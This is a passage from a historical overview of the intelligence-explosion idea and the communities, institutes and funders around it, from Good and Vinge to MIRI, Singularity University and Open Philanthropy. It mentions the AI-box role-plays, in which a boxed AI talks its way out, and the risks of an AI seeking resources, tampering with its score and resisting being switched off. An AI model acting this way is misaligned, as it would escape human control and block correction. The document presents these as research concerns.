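# The intelligence explosion idea as a community and funding phenomenon in the technology industry

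## The idea of an intelligence explosion and the groups that took it up

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems designing better AI systems, which then do the same. This process is called recursive self-improvement. For most of the idea's history, only a few mathematicians, some science-fiction writers and the members of internet mailing lists took it up. By 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were talking about it in interviews, and investors were putting hundreds of millions of dollars into start-ups that pursue it. One can study how people and institutions brought about this change without first settling whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

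### Good's argument

The argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He set out to offer a theory of how the brain works, because he thought a designer would need one, and he guessed that the first machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The passage that people remember is short, and it runs like this:

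1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. (People designed the first one, and it designs better than people do, so it should be able to improve on itself.)
4. The better machines are better designers too, so the same reasoning applies to them. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

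Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ...". People who repeat the passage tend to leave out this condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, quoted the passage in a history of the transhumanist movement but stopped just before the condition.

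If one accepts the definition, the first three steps are hard to dispute, but they don't justify the word "unquestionably". Each machine could be better than the last while the gains shrink every time, until the process levels off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, supplied the missing condition in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had a different name when he co-founded it. An explosion requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction.

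Suppose each improvement leads to an average of 0.8 more. The first improvement leads to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, and the series adds up to five improvements in all before stopping. If the average is 1.1, the series keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit. We can't tell from Good's definition whether the average is above or below one, and critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet think that diminishing returns or other constraints will prevent runaway growth.

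*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, has since divided the loop into three, in which AI improves its own software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training a new model. The chip production loop has the longest because it requires building factories. A software loop too weak to cause an explosion by itself might still cause one once AI was also improving chips, so a slow start would not refute Good's argument.

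His date was simply wrong. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

### Vinge's horizon and Kurzweil's curve

Much of the talk about an intelligence explosion goes on under another word, "singularity", and that word has carried at least two other ideas.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, at which point "our models must be discarded". He wrote that this intelligence could arise in computers, in computer networks, through close links between people and computers, or through biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

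Vinge accepted Good's runaway loop but thought Good had missed its worst consequence, which was that such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He also made a claim about the limits of knowledge, reporting that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not write convincingly about minds better than their own. Five years later, after a public debate with critics, Vinge reduced his position to two points, which were much milder than the claim that we would have to throw away all our models. He held that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than any before it.

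The American inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same word for a much more regular process. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technical progress grows exponentially and that the rate of growth is itself rising. His best evidence was the speed of computers per dollar, which by his figures doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He estimated that the overall pace of progress doubles every decade, and inferred that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The steep part of such a curve would look like a break in history to someone living through it, but Kurzweil insisted that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and he thought we could say quite a lot about what comes afterwards.

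Kurzweil's essay also describes a feedback loop, in which superintelligent scientists use their intelligence to become more intelligent. But he treats this loop as the continuation of a curve that he traces back to the first living cells.

In his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people kept mashing the three ideas into "Singularity paste". The ideas support each other in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, a prediction for 2099 that extends a smooth trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both Vinge and Good. Vinge says that nobody can see that far, and according to Good, progress should speed up and leave the old trend behind.

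### One example: AI systems that speed up AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 about the prospect of an AI company's own systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. Seventeen of them described much the same path, in which AI tools first make human researchers faster, then take over parts of projects, and finally run whole cycles of research alone.

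On Good's account, the most important factor is the time between generations of AI. If the first AI-designed successor takes twelve months, the next six, the one after that three, and so on, an endless series of generations would in theory fit within two years. In practice, a shortage of chips, electricity or experimental results would end the series first, and the dispute is over how far it would get before then.

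If each generation takes twelve months and brings the same proportional gain, growth is exponential, which is closer to Kurzweil's picture. He sees AI systems that do research as the latest in a long line of tools that made better tools. On his view, a forecaster should be able to plot past progress on a logarithmic scale and extend the straight line to estimate roughly when each level of capability will arrive. A sudden jump off that line would be evidence against his view.

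Vinge's idea implies that once AI systems out-think the people who run them, those people will be unable to foresee what the next systems will do. It does not predict whether those systems will arrive in a week or a decade. One interviewee, a research scientist at a leading AI company, defended the word "singularity" as describing "an event horizon" past which they could not see.

Field and colleagues found that most participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" more or less interchangeably. Company leaders do too, which makes their statements hard to check. In the summer of 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that we are now "in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same. Yet Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that humans at that time still chose the research goals, validated the results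 and ran the computing infrastructure. Altman's claim was premature if he meant Good's loop running without humans, but defensible if he meant a steep part of Kurzweil's curve. If he meant Vinge's horizon, it is hard to say what would show him to be right or wrong.

### The groups

Several movements took up these ideas, and they share a good many members.

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley in 1927. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the movement more respectable in universities. Bostrom wrote that transhumanists hold "diverging views" on the singularity, with some thinking it likely and others expecting that AI will never bring any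 very sudden change.

The extropians were a Californian and originally libertarian branch of the same movement. Their leader, the philosopher Max More, did not originate a doctrine of an intelligence explosion. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) called extropianism a "brand" of transhumanism and listed fifteen technologies that would speed up the transformation of human life. Artificial intelligence was tenth, after virtual reality and "swift electronic communications". In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), Kurzweil asked More what had led him to the subject, and More said he began from dissatisfaction with the limits of human wisdom, emotion and senses.

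The extropians' email list mattered more than their principles. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the argument then moved to the list for two weeks (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Hanson doubts that a takeoff would be sudden. He expects change to speed up gradually across the whole economy until it is very fast.

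A singularitarian not only expects a singularity but also acts to bring it about or make it go well. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that Kurzweil, the singularity's most famous prophet, cared only about predicting it and met any talk of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". Most of the institutions that followed came from people who, like Yudkowsky, wanted to influence it.

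The rationalist community grew around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and is centred in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members try to reason better using probability theory and research on cognitive bias. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, so AI was among its subjects from the start, but a person can learn to think in probabilities without expecting an intelligence explosion.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide which donations and careers do the most good. Many effective altruists give to global health charities or work against factory farming. Others accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. That view readily leads people to worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and then about AI as a possible source of that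 risk.

The AI safety community consists of overlapping groups of researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Some of them work inside the frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others), which train the most capable models. Belief in an intelligence explosion has the most practical consequences in this community, but it is optional even here, because a powerful system could do great harm whether people or an AI designed it. Yudkowsky has come to think that ordinary improvement by human engineers may produce dangerous leaps before any self-improvement loop begins. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, considers an intelligence explosion very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff.

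Membership in these groups is a poor guide to what any one person expects. But the groups tend to take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, and they have a fair number of friends, readers and donors in common.

### Timeline

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Good publishes his argument for an intelligence explosion. |
| 1988 | Max More and Tom Morrow bring out the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. The Extropy Institute follows in 1992. |
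| 1993 | Vinge presents his paper on the singularity at a NASA-sponsored symposium. |
| 1998 | Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association. Hanson organises the debate on Vinge. |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. |
| 2005 | Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near* and puts the event at about 2045. |
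| 2009 | LessWrong opens, three years after Overcoming Bias. Singularity University opens in Silicon Valley. |
| 2011 | Effective altruism gets its name. |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which brings the argument to a wide audience. |
| 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX goes bankrupt. Its founder had been a major funder of effective altruism. |
| 2026 | Altman and Musk say that the singularity has begun. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind places us in its "foothills". |

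### Four explanations and five disputes

Participants and scholars explain in different ways why this idea, among the many speculations of the 1960s, acquired a community and then an industry. Participants say that the danger is real and was neglected, so somebody had to build a field to deal with it. Some scholars of religion see a secular apocalypse, with a promised end of history and a chance of salvation. Yudkowsky had already dismissed a cruder version of that reading, labeled "geek religion", in 2007. Critics of ideology ask whose interests the idea serves, and point to wealthy donors and technology companies. Sociologists of knowledge study how the community produces its claims and decides which to trust.

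These explanations can all be partly true. They come apart on five questions where there is some evidence to go on:

- Do training programmes and conferences persuade people, or do they select people who already agree?
- Did donors' money create the conviction, and can those who receive it be independent?
- Do people believe in an explosion because of the evidence, or because of where they work?
- Did the warnings speed up the development that they warned of?
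- Is the community's influence on governments and elections out of proportion?

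## From mailing lists to institutes, summits and a business school

In the 1990s the community existed mostly over email. The extropians' list, where Hanson held his 1998 debate on Vinge, originally admitted only paying members and barred them from passing on its messages. Nobody archived the early years. The loss horrified Yudkowsky (1999), then nineteen, who compared it in *Re: Nextropians* to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

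### The extropian list

The people Hanson invited to criticise Vinge give some idea of the list's reach. They included Good, the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian, along with people from the list such as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the programmer Hal Finney.

Hanson saved some of what followed as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He doubted this because progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and because computers had become far faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking power to matter, but that once they made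 up most of it, problem-solving ability could grow as fast as computing power. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument and pointed out that problem-solving ability would then double perhaps every two years. That would be astonishing for an economy, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Another member, Damien Sullivan, thought much of the change had already happened, since companies make things like the Boeing 747 that no single person understands. Vinge called it foolish to bet, but he ranked a very hard takeoff as most likely, meaning an extremely rapid rise once superhuman intelligence exists. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

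Hanson eventually gave up trying to hold everyone to a single analysis. He found that many people expected big, fast change, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Field and colleagues found much the same confusion among AI researchers 27 years later.

There was no money in any of this in the 1990s, so people weren't drawn to the idea by a salary. More recalled in the newsletter Roots of Progress that this was "before Silicon Valley gave millions to organizations that grew out of our ...". Some of them are still arguing about the idea. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes an online debate on the future of AI between More, Yudkowsky and two other veterans of the list.

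### Lists for people who wanted to act

Yudkowsky thought the extropians talked too much and did too little. In April 1999 he announced a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) repeated a common complaint that nobody talking on the older list had the resources to do anything. His first priority was therefore to attract "Internet tycoons", science-fiction authors and AI researchers. He thought singularitarians had plenty of brains but not enough money, so he would relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. He hoped the tycoons would make the enthusiasts more pragmatic and become more dedicated themselves.

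He also banned discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle and, with narrow exceptions, of philosophy, ethics and morality. Anyone who wanted to discuss those subjects could go back to the extropians. Yet the movement that began this way later spent most of its effort on whether a superintelligence would be good for people.

Applicants to the mailing list had to tell Yudkowsky how long they had known about the singularity and which projects interested them. Its members were therefore people who already agreed with the idea, although the list's approved topics included ways to popularise it elsewhere.

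A second list, SL4, opened in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", on a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how much of the future a person can take in stride. Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that someone at level two should be able to think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". SL4 members were supposed to be comfortable with much more. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said it preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. The community was small. According to the web page for SL4's chat room, a dozen or more people were there at any hour, many of whom also frequented the extropian and immortalist rooms. The page listed meeting times in "Singularity Standard Time", which was the time in Atlanta, Georgia.

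On SL4 the argument moved from whether a takeoff would happen to what anyone should do about it. In May 2003 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that members disagreed about safety because they expected AI to develop at different speeds. Governments and reviewers would have time to inspect AI that arrived gradually, but not a program that suddenly improved itself in a basement. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, took the gradual view and argued for regulation in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, and thought voters would demand action once machines began to surprise them.

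The obvious objection was that rules would slow careful projects and let a careless one win. Hibbard answered that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project could outspend them many times over. By his account, most members of SL4 and the institute Yudkowsky had founded by then wanted no regulation at all.

Some people thought that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers kept it in a sealed computer and only talked to it. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this idea by playing such an AI in separate conversations with two volunteer gatekeepers, and both let him out, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Two role-plays are little evidence about machines, but they do show that a determined person could talk at least two people out of a decision they had meant to stick to, and members went on citing them for years.

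### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky found his backers on the old extropian mailing list. Sabine Atkins (2000) wrote in *Introducing another Atkins* that she had joined the list at the end of 1998, met her husband Brian there, and moved from Germany to the United States. In July 2000 the couple and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the couple's money. When Natasha Vita-More of the Extropy Institute asked whether the new body meant to research the singularity or to "exercise a belief system", Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Brian Atkins (2000) relayed this exchange in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* and added that somebody else was taking care of the "other stuff", such as conferences and spreading the idea.

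The plan was to build a "seed AI", a program simple enough for people to write and capable of rewriting itself. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) assumed that such a program would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". The business plan in Yudkowsky's *Re: What's in store for 2008?* was to get tax-exempt status, make the design detailed enough for engineers, raise money from foundations or individuals, and then hire the engineers and start work. The institute received tax-exempt status in April 2001. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky announced that it was also starting to "evangelize" for benevolent AI among other AI projects.

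By October 2000, Yudkowsky was already using a calculation to argue for donations. He told the extropians that a donation to the Extropy Institute did about a hundred times as much good as one to the Red Cross. He reasoned that some six billion people were alive, so if the institute spent $1 million over its lifetime and contributed a hundredth of one percent to a good outcome, that would be equivalent to saving 600,000 lives, or six for every ten dollars. He doubted that the Red Cross could save six more people with another thousand dollars.

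The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends on the hundredth of one percent, for which he had no evidence. Samantha Atkins, a software engineer and no relation of the founders, objected that it was "not at all clear" that reaching the singularity would save lives rather than destroy them. If it might do either, hurrying it could do more harm than good. Brian Atkins (2000), in *Re: JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!*, answered that Yudkowsky meant a friendly singularity, which assumed what she was questioning. A decade later, effective altruists routinely made such comparisons, and critics raised both objections again.

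### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent machine, left to decide what to do next, would decide well. Skill at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals a machine has, so a superintelligence need not care about human morality unless its designers make sure it does. By June 2001 he was treating this as a design problem, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out an architecture meant to make an AI benevolent.

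But he kept going, and in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) blamed this partly on status. A would-be inventor of general AI who says "I'm not ready to write code" loses colleagues' respect and the public's interest. The larger reason was that he did not feel, "on a gut level", that the project could end in disaster. He had grown up thinking of the future as indestructible. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he assumed that if people lived to see a singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong.

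In late 2002 he reviewed his 1997 AI proposals and concluded that they would have been fatal if they had worked, and that he had spent six years building clever arguments for running the risk. He resolved to stay put until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

This is a convert's story, told six years later in a series of essays that urged readers to change their minds, so it may be tidier than the events. Documents from the time suggest a more gradual change. According to the *Timeline*, the institute's tax filings gave its purpose from the start as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and it did not give up on building one after 2002. In *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (2004), Tyler Emerson, the new executive director, still promised the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of things that people can. Emerson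 reported that the design was close to completion and that the programming team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. But the institute would no longer start a project that might endanger humanity until somebody had proved that the result would be good for everyone.

### Silicon Valley and the Summits

The organisation had little money for its ambitions. In March and April 2004 its largest gifts were $7,000 and $1,200, and its five regular donors gave a total of $280 a month. Emerson was looking for donors to match $10,000 in gifts, all for what the bulletin called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. To publicise the organisation, volunteers were planning a website on the failings of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, timed to coincide with the release of the film *I, Robot*.

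In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area. That December the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, agreed to match gifts of up to $100,000, ten times the sum Emerson had sought the year before. Thiel joined the board of advisers in February 2006. Yudkowsky had tried to meet people like Thiel through his 1999 list, but succeeded only after the institute moved.

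Three months later, Kurzweil, Thiel and the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a wide-ranging conference on the future of technology. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the organisers' record, lists the talks by year and gives the usual attendance as over 800.

| Year | Place | From the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford University | Kurzweil on hard and soft takeoff; Bostrom on AI and existential risks; the environmentalist Bill McKibben, "Being good enough" |
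| 2007 | San Francisco | Thiel on financial markets and the singularity; the roboticist Rodney Brooks, "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event" |
| 2008 | San Jose | Intel's technology chief, Justin Rattner, on Moore's law; a debate between Kurzweil and the science writer John Horgan |
| 2009 | New York | The philosopher David Chalmers on simulation; a panel on venture capital |
| 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis on a new approach to AGI; Shane Legg on measuring intelligence; the magician and sceptic James Randi |
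| 2011 | New York | Two IBM speakers on commercialising its Watson system; Dmitry Itskov on "Immortality 2045" |
| 2012 | San Francisco | The psychologist Daniel Kahneman; the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, "AI and the Barrier of Meaning"; Vinge |

The programme is the best evidence of what speakers gained. Those with ambitious, unfunded projects could describe them to an audience that included investors. In 2007 an entrepreneur gave a talk with "Funding" in its title, and in 2008 Goertzel presented OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI. Hassabis and Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met Thiel through the 2010 Summit. Investors heard about such projects years before the wider market took an interest.

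Established scientists had less to gain from speaking, beyond a large audience and some press attention, but they also had little to lose. Brooks, Horgan and Mitchell were hardly believers, and with speakers like Kahneman and the psychologist Steven Pinker on the list, accepting an invitation did not look like endorsing anything in particular.

The institute gained respectability from its speakers, and perhaps also a mention in the standard textbook on AI. Peter Norvig of Google, who spoke at its summits in 2007 and 2012, co-wrote the textbook, and the third edition, in December 2009, was the first to mention Yudkowsky and Friendly AI. The tradeoff was a loss of focus. By 2012 an audience that came for the singularity also heard about viruses, personal genomics and the history of violence.

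### Essays on reasoning and a public for AI risk

Unlike the Summits, which brought in famous people for a weekend, Yudkowsky's writing brought in readers who stayed. He had planned for years to recruit people through writing. In April 2003, he told SL4 that the institute needed bright programmers and that he meant to write a book about rationality to attract them.

The book began as blog posts. Hanson launched Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a blog about errors in human judgement, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. In February 2009 Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, where readers could write their own posts and vote on each other's. By April he had completed the "Sequences", a very long series of essays that starts with belief, evidence and probability and goes on to the dangers of AI.

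A reader who came to learn about reasoning might leave worried about AI. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, for example, is about changing your mind. Its lesson, that a good argument for taking a risk doesn't protect you from the risk, is useful to anybody, but its example is a man who nearly devoted his life to building something lethal. To follow the lesson, you have to take the example seriously for a few minutes. Readers who do this for a few hundred similar essays become familiar with the idea of AI catastrophe.

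Readers debated the approach under the same essay. Shane Legg, two years before he helped to found DeepMind, argued that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on safety first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there was no point in getting to a bad outcome faster. A third called the approach "batty as hell" and compared it to preparing to write a great novel by thinking about it all one's life.

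The best-known argument on the public blog Overcoming Bias was between its two main authors, Hanson and Yudkowsky. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, date it to late 2008, with a second debate held live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a hard takeoff. Much of the argument continued their 1998 dispute on a members' list, where Yudkowsky had claimed that a few big insights might be enough for AI and Hanson had replied that progress seemed to need many small ones.

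LessWrong soon began to bring people to the institute. In 2009 the institute started taking visiting fellows, who worked there for a few weeks, and many of them had first heard of it through the site. From 2010 Yudkowsky also wrote a novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 said the story had introduced them to the institute.

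Many of LessWrong's first users came from the extropian list, SL4 and similar places and were already convinced, so the essays didn't convert them. The Harry Potter readers are better evidence of persuasion, since most people don't read fan fiction to find out about superintelligence. But four donors is a small sample, and we don't know what they believed beforehand.

The institute also received its harshest public criticism on LessWrong. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted a long critique there. He thought that the institute's arguments were too speculative and that it had little to show for its work. Readers made the critique, for a time, the most popular post in the site's history, although it attacked the organisation that had brought them together.

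A year earlier Karnofsky had discussed the institute with one of its donors, the Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn. A young scientist named Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, joined the first call.

### Singularity University

In a 2009 TED talk, Kurzweil announced Singularity University, which he had founded with Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize competitions. It started as a nonprofit with a campus at the NASA Research Park in Silicon Valley. Its main course was a ten-week summer programme for people who wanted to use technology to address large global problems. It was not an accredited university and still isn't.

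Companies paid for much of the school's work. Google gave $1.5 million a year for a time, and other backers included Nokia, Autodesk, Genentech and Cisco. The school also sold short courses to executives, which now run for five days, and started an accelerator for companies that hoped to "change the lives of a billion people". One of the school's student groups founded Matternet, a drone delivery company, in 2011.

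The teaching rested on Kurzweil's curve and depended little on Good's loop. Singularity University (2012) described its mission as preparing leaders to "understand and use exponentially advancing technologies", and listed AI and robotics as one area of study alongside energy, medicine, nanotechnology, design and several others. If computing, gene sequencing and solar power all get cheaper at a steady exponential rate, a manager who plans for slow change will make expensive mistakes. That lesson would be just as useful if machines never designed better machines.

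The school began converting to a for-profit company in 2012 and finished in 2013. By 2018, when it raised $32 million in a round that Boeing co-led, some faculty were complaining about its focus on profit. The school had found a way to make money from the idea of the singularity, which the Singularity Institute never did. In 2011 the institute's offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

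The two organisations depended on different people for money. A school that sells courses to corporations is unlikely to tell them that their technology might kill everyone, and a charity funded by people who worry about AI has little reason to tell them to stop worrying. This helps to explain why the two messages diverged, though it does not make either of them false.

### The parting of 2012 and 2013

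On 6 December 2012, Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit. It also bought the Singularity Institute's name and the web address singularity.org. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that the money would help hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. On 30 January 2013, the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

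This can partly be seen as a split between people who promoted optimism and people who warned of danger. The institute had been growing more concerned with danger for years. Its founders had set out to create a superintelligence, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

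It had also lost its most prominent optimist. Goertzel had become the institute's director of research in 2007, and it had helped to launch OpenCog the following year. Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, later complained that no one at the institute had written down a clear argument for its central fear, so he had to construct one himself. It ran roughly as follows:

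1. Someone builds an advanced AGI without a proof that it will be friendly.
2. It probably has a hard takeoff.
3. The resulting superhuman mind is probably one of the vast majority of possible minds that don't fit well with human values, which are complex and fragile.
4. So it probably won't keep people happy, or keep them around at all.

Goertzel thought this made sense if you accepted the premises, which he did not. People who agree with him should want to build AGI soon, while people who accept the premises should want nobody to build it until the proof exists, so the two groups cannot easily run a research programme together.

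The sale was friendly. Singularity University's chief executive praised the institute's "serious research", and the institute agreed to help produce some later Summits. Muehlhauser also had practical reasons to sell. Karnofsky's critique was seven months old, and the obvious response was to do more research and less publicity. Conferences also take a lot of staff time. In 2009 the institute had discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, which gave it another reason to put its affairs in order. The sale separated the optimists from the worriers, but there is little sign that either side intended this.

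MIRI did not entirely give up its first ambition. Its new mission statement in 2013 focused on research, raising awareness and giving advice, but MIRI kept the option of building, "as necessary", a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane goals.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

The warning reached a wide readership in 2014 through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published that summer. Bostrom had taken part in the extropian list and spoken at the first Summit, and by then he was running the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. According to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky's work on a runaway intelligence explosion influenced the book.

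Readers of SL4 would have recognised most of Bostrom's argument. He held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we cannot count on an intelligent machine to be kind. He also argued that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would each do better with more resources and worse if somebody switched it off. If the takeoff is fast, the first such machine might become too powerful to correct before anyone notices what its goal is. These arguments don't prove that a fast takeoff will happen, and Bostrom treated the speed of takeoff as an open question.

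The book's form and audience were new. It was written by a philosopher, published by a university press, and laid out and answered the objections, so people could cite it to readers who knew nothing of the mailing lists. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Donations to MIRI and similar groups rose over the next year. By October 2015 the Future of Life Institute was introducing the danger to general readers, in its profile *MIRI* (2015), as a concern of "prominent experts in computer science, psychology, and economics".

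## The participants' case: a neglected danger needed a field of its own

The donors who came forward after *Superintelligence* were paying people to think about a machine that did not exist, and paying others to find more people to do the thinking. Participants justify this with an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems may come to do most of the work of AI research.
2. If they do, each generation will help to build the next, and progress may become very fast.
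3. People would then have little time to develop safety methods once the danger was obvious, so they need to do much of the work beforehand.
4. Universities and companies will not pay for enough of that work.
5. So anyone who recruits people to it, or raises money for it, reduces the risk.

The word "may" is enough for the first two steps, because participants weigh the size of a disaster by its probability.

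Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, had a shorter version of this case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined its staff in 2019 to investigate the beliefs behind its spending. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled an early summary of those beliefs: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

Holden Karnofsky, who had harshly criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, was making much of its case four years later. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced that Open Philanthropy would make the subject a major priority. He defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it within twenty years at 10% or more, and was more confident that it was at least 1%. He expected AI to do good on the whole, but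 thought that misuse or an accident could be catastrophic.

He had long doubted the third step, because safety research done today will probably be useless if future AI works quite differently. He changed his mind partly because twenty years is not very long, and partly because researchers described problems to him that they could already work on. For example, DeepMind had a program that learned to play Atari games by trying to raise its score. A much more capable system might achieve the goal its designers wrote down in a way they hadn't intended, by tampering with whatever records the score to get the highest possible result and then preventing anyone from switching it off.

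On the fourth step, Karnofsky thought that academic AI research gave people little incentive to study such risks. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* similarly says that companies' commercial incentives to invest in safety are comparatively weak. A company that prevents a global catastrophe pays the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. Companies do have reason to pay for safety that makes a product more useful, so the premise holds only for other kinds of safety.

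The last step in the argument treats recruitment as a kind of safety work. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya compares doing some research yourself with spending the same time persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of it. If persuading the friend takes a month and the career lasts thirty years, success brings 360 months of work for one month of persuasion, so it is worth trying even if it succeeds only once in a hundred attempts. This assumes that the friend would not have entered the field anyway and that some people eventually stop recruiting and do the research. It also assumes that the research does good, since recruiting would multiply any harm it did.

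The method had some historical support. In 2017 Open Philanthropy published Luke Muehlhauser's case studies of young fields, including bioethics, geriatrics, cryonics and the conservative legal movement. He found that the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. But a funder can make a field grow whether or not its subject is important. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that growing the field was not certain to be the right strategy, but said that it at least gave the funder something to measure.

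### How effective altruists rank causes

Effective altruists compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns this into arithmetic. (80,000 Hours is a careers advice organisation within effective altruism, and it calls the first two "scale" and "solvability".) The three are:

- **Importance:** how much good would it do to solve the whole problem?
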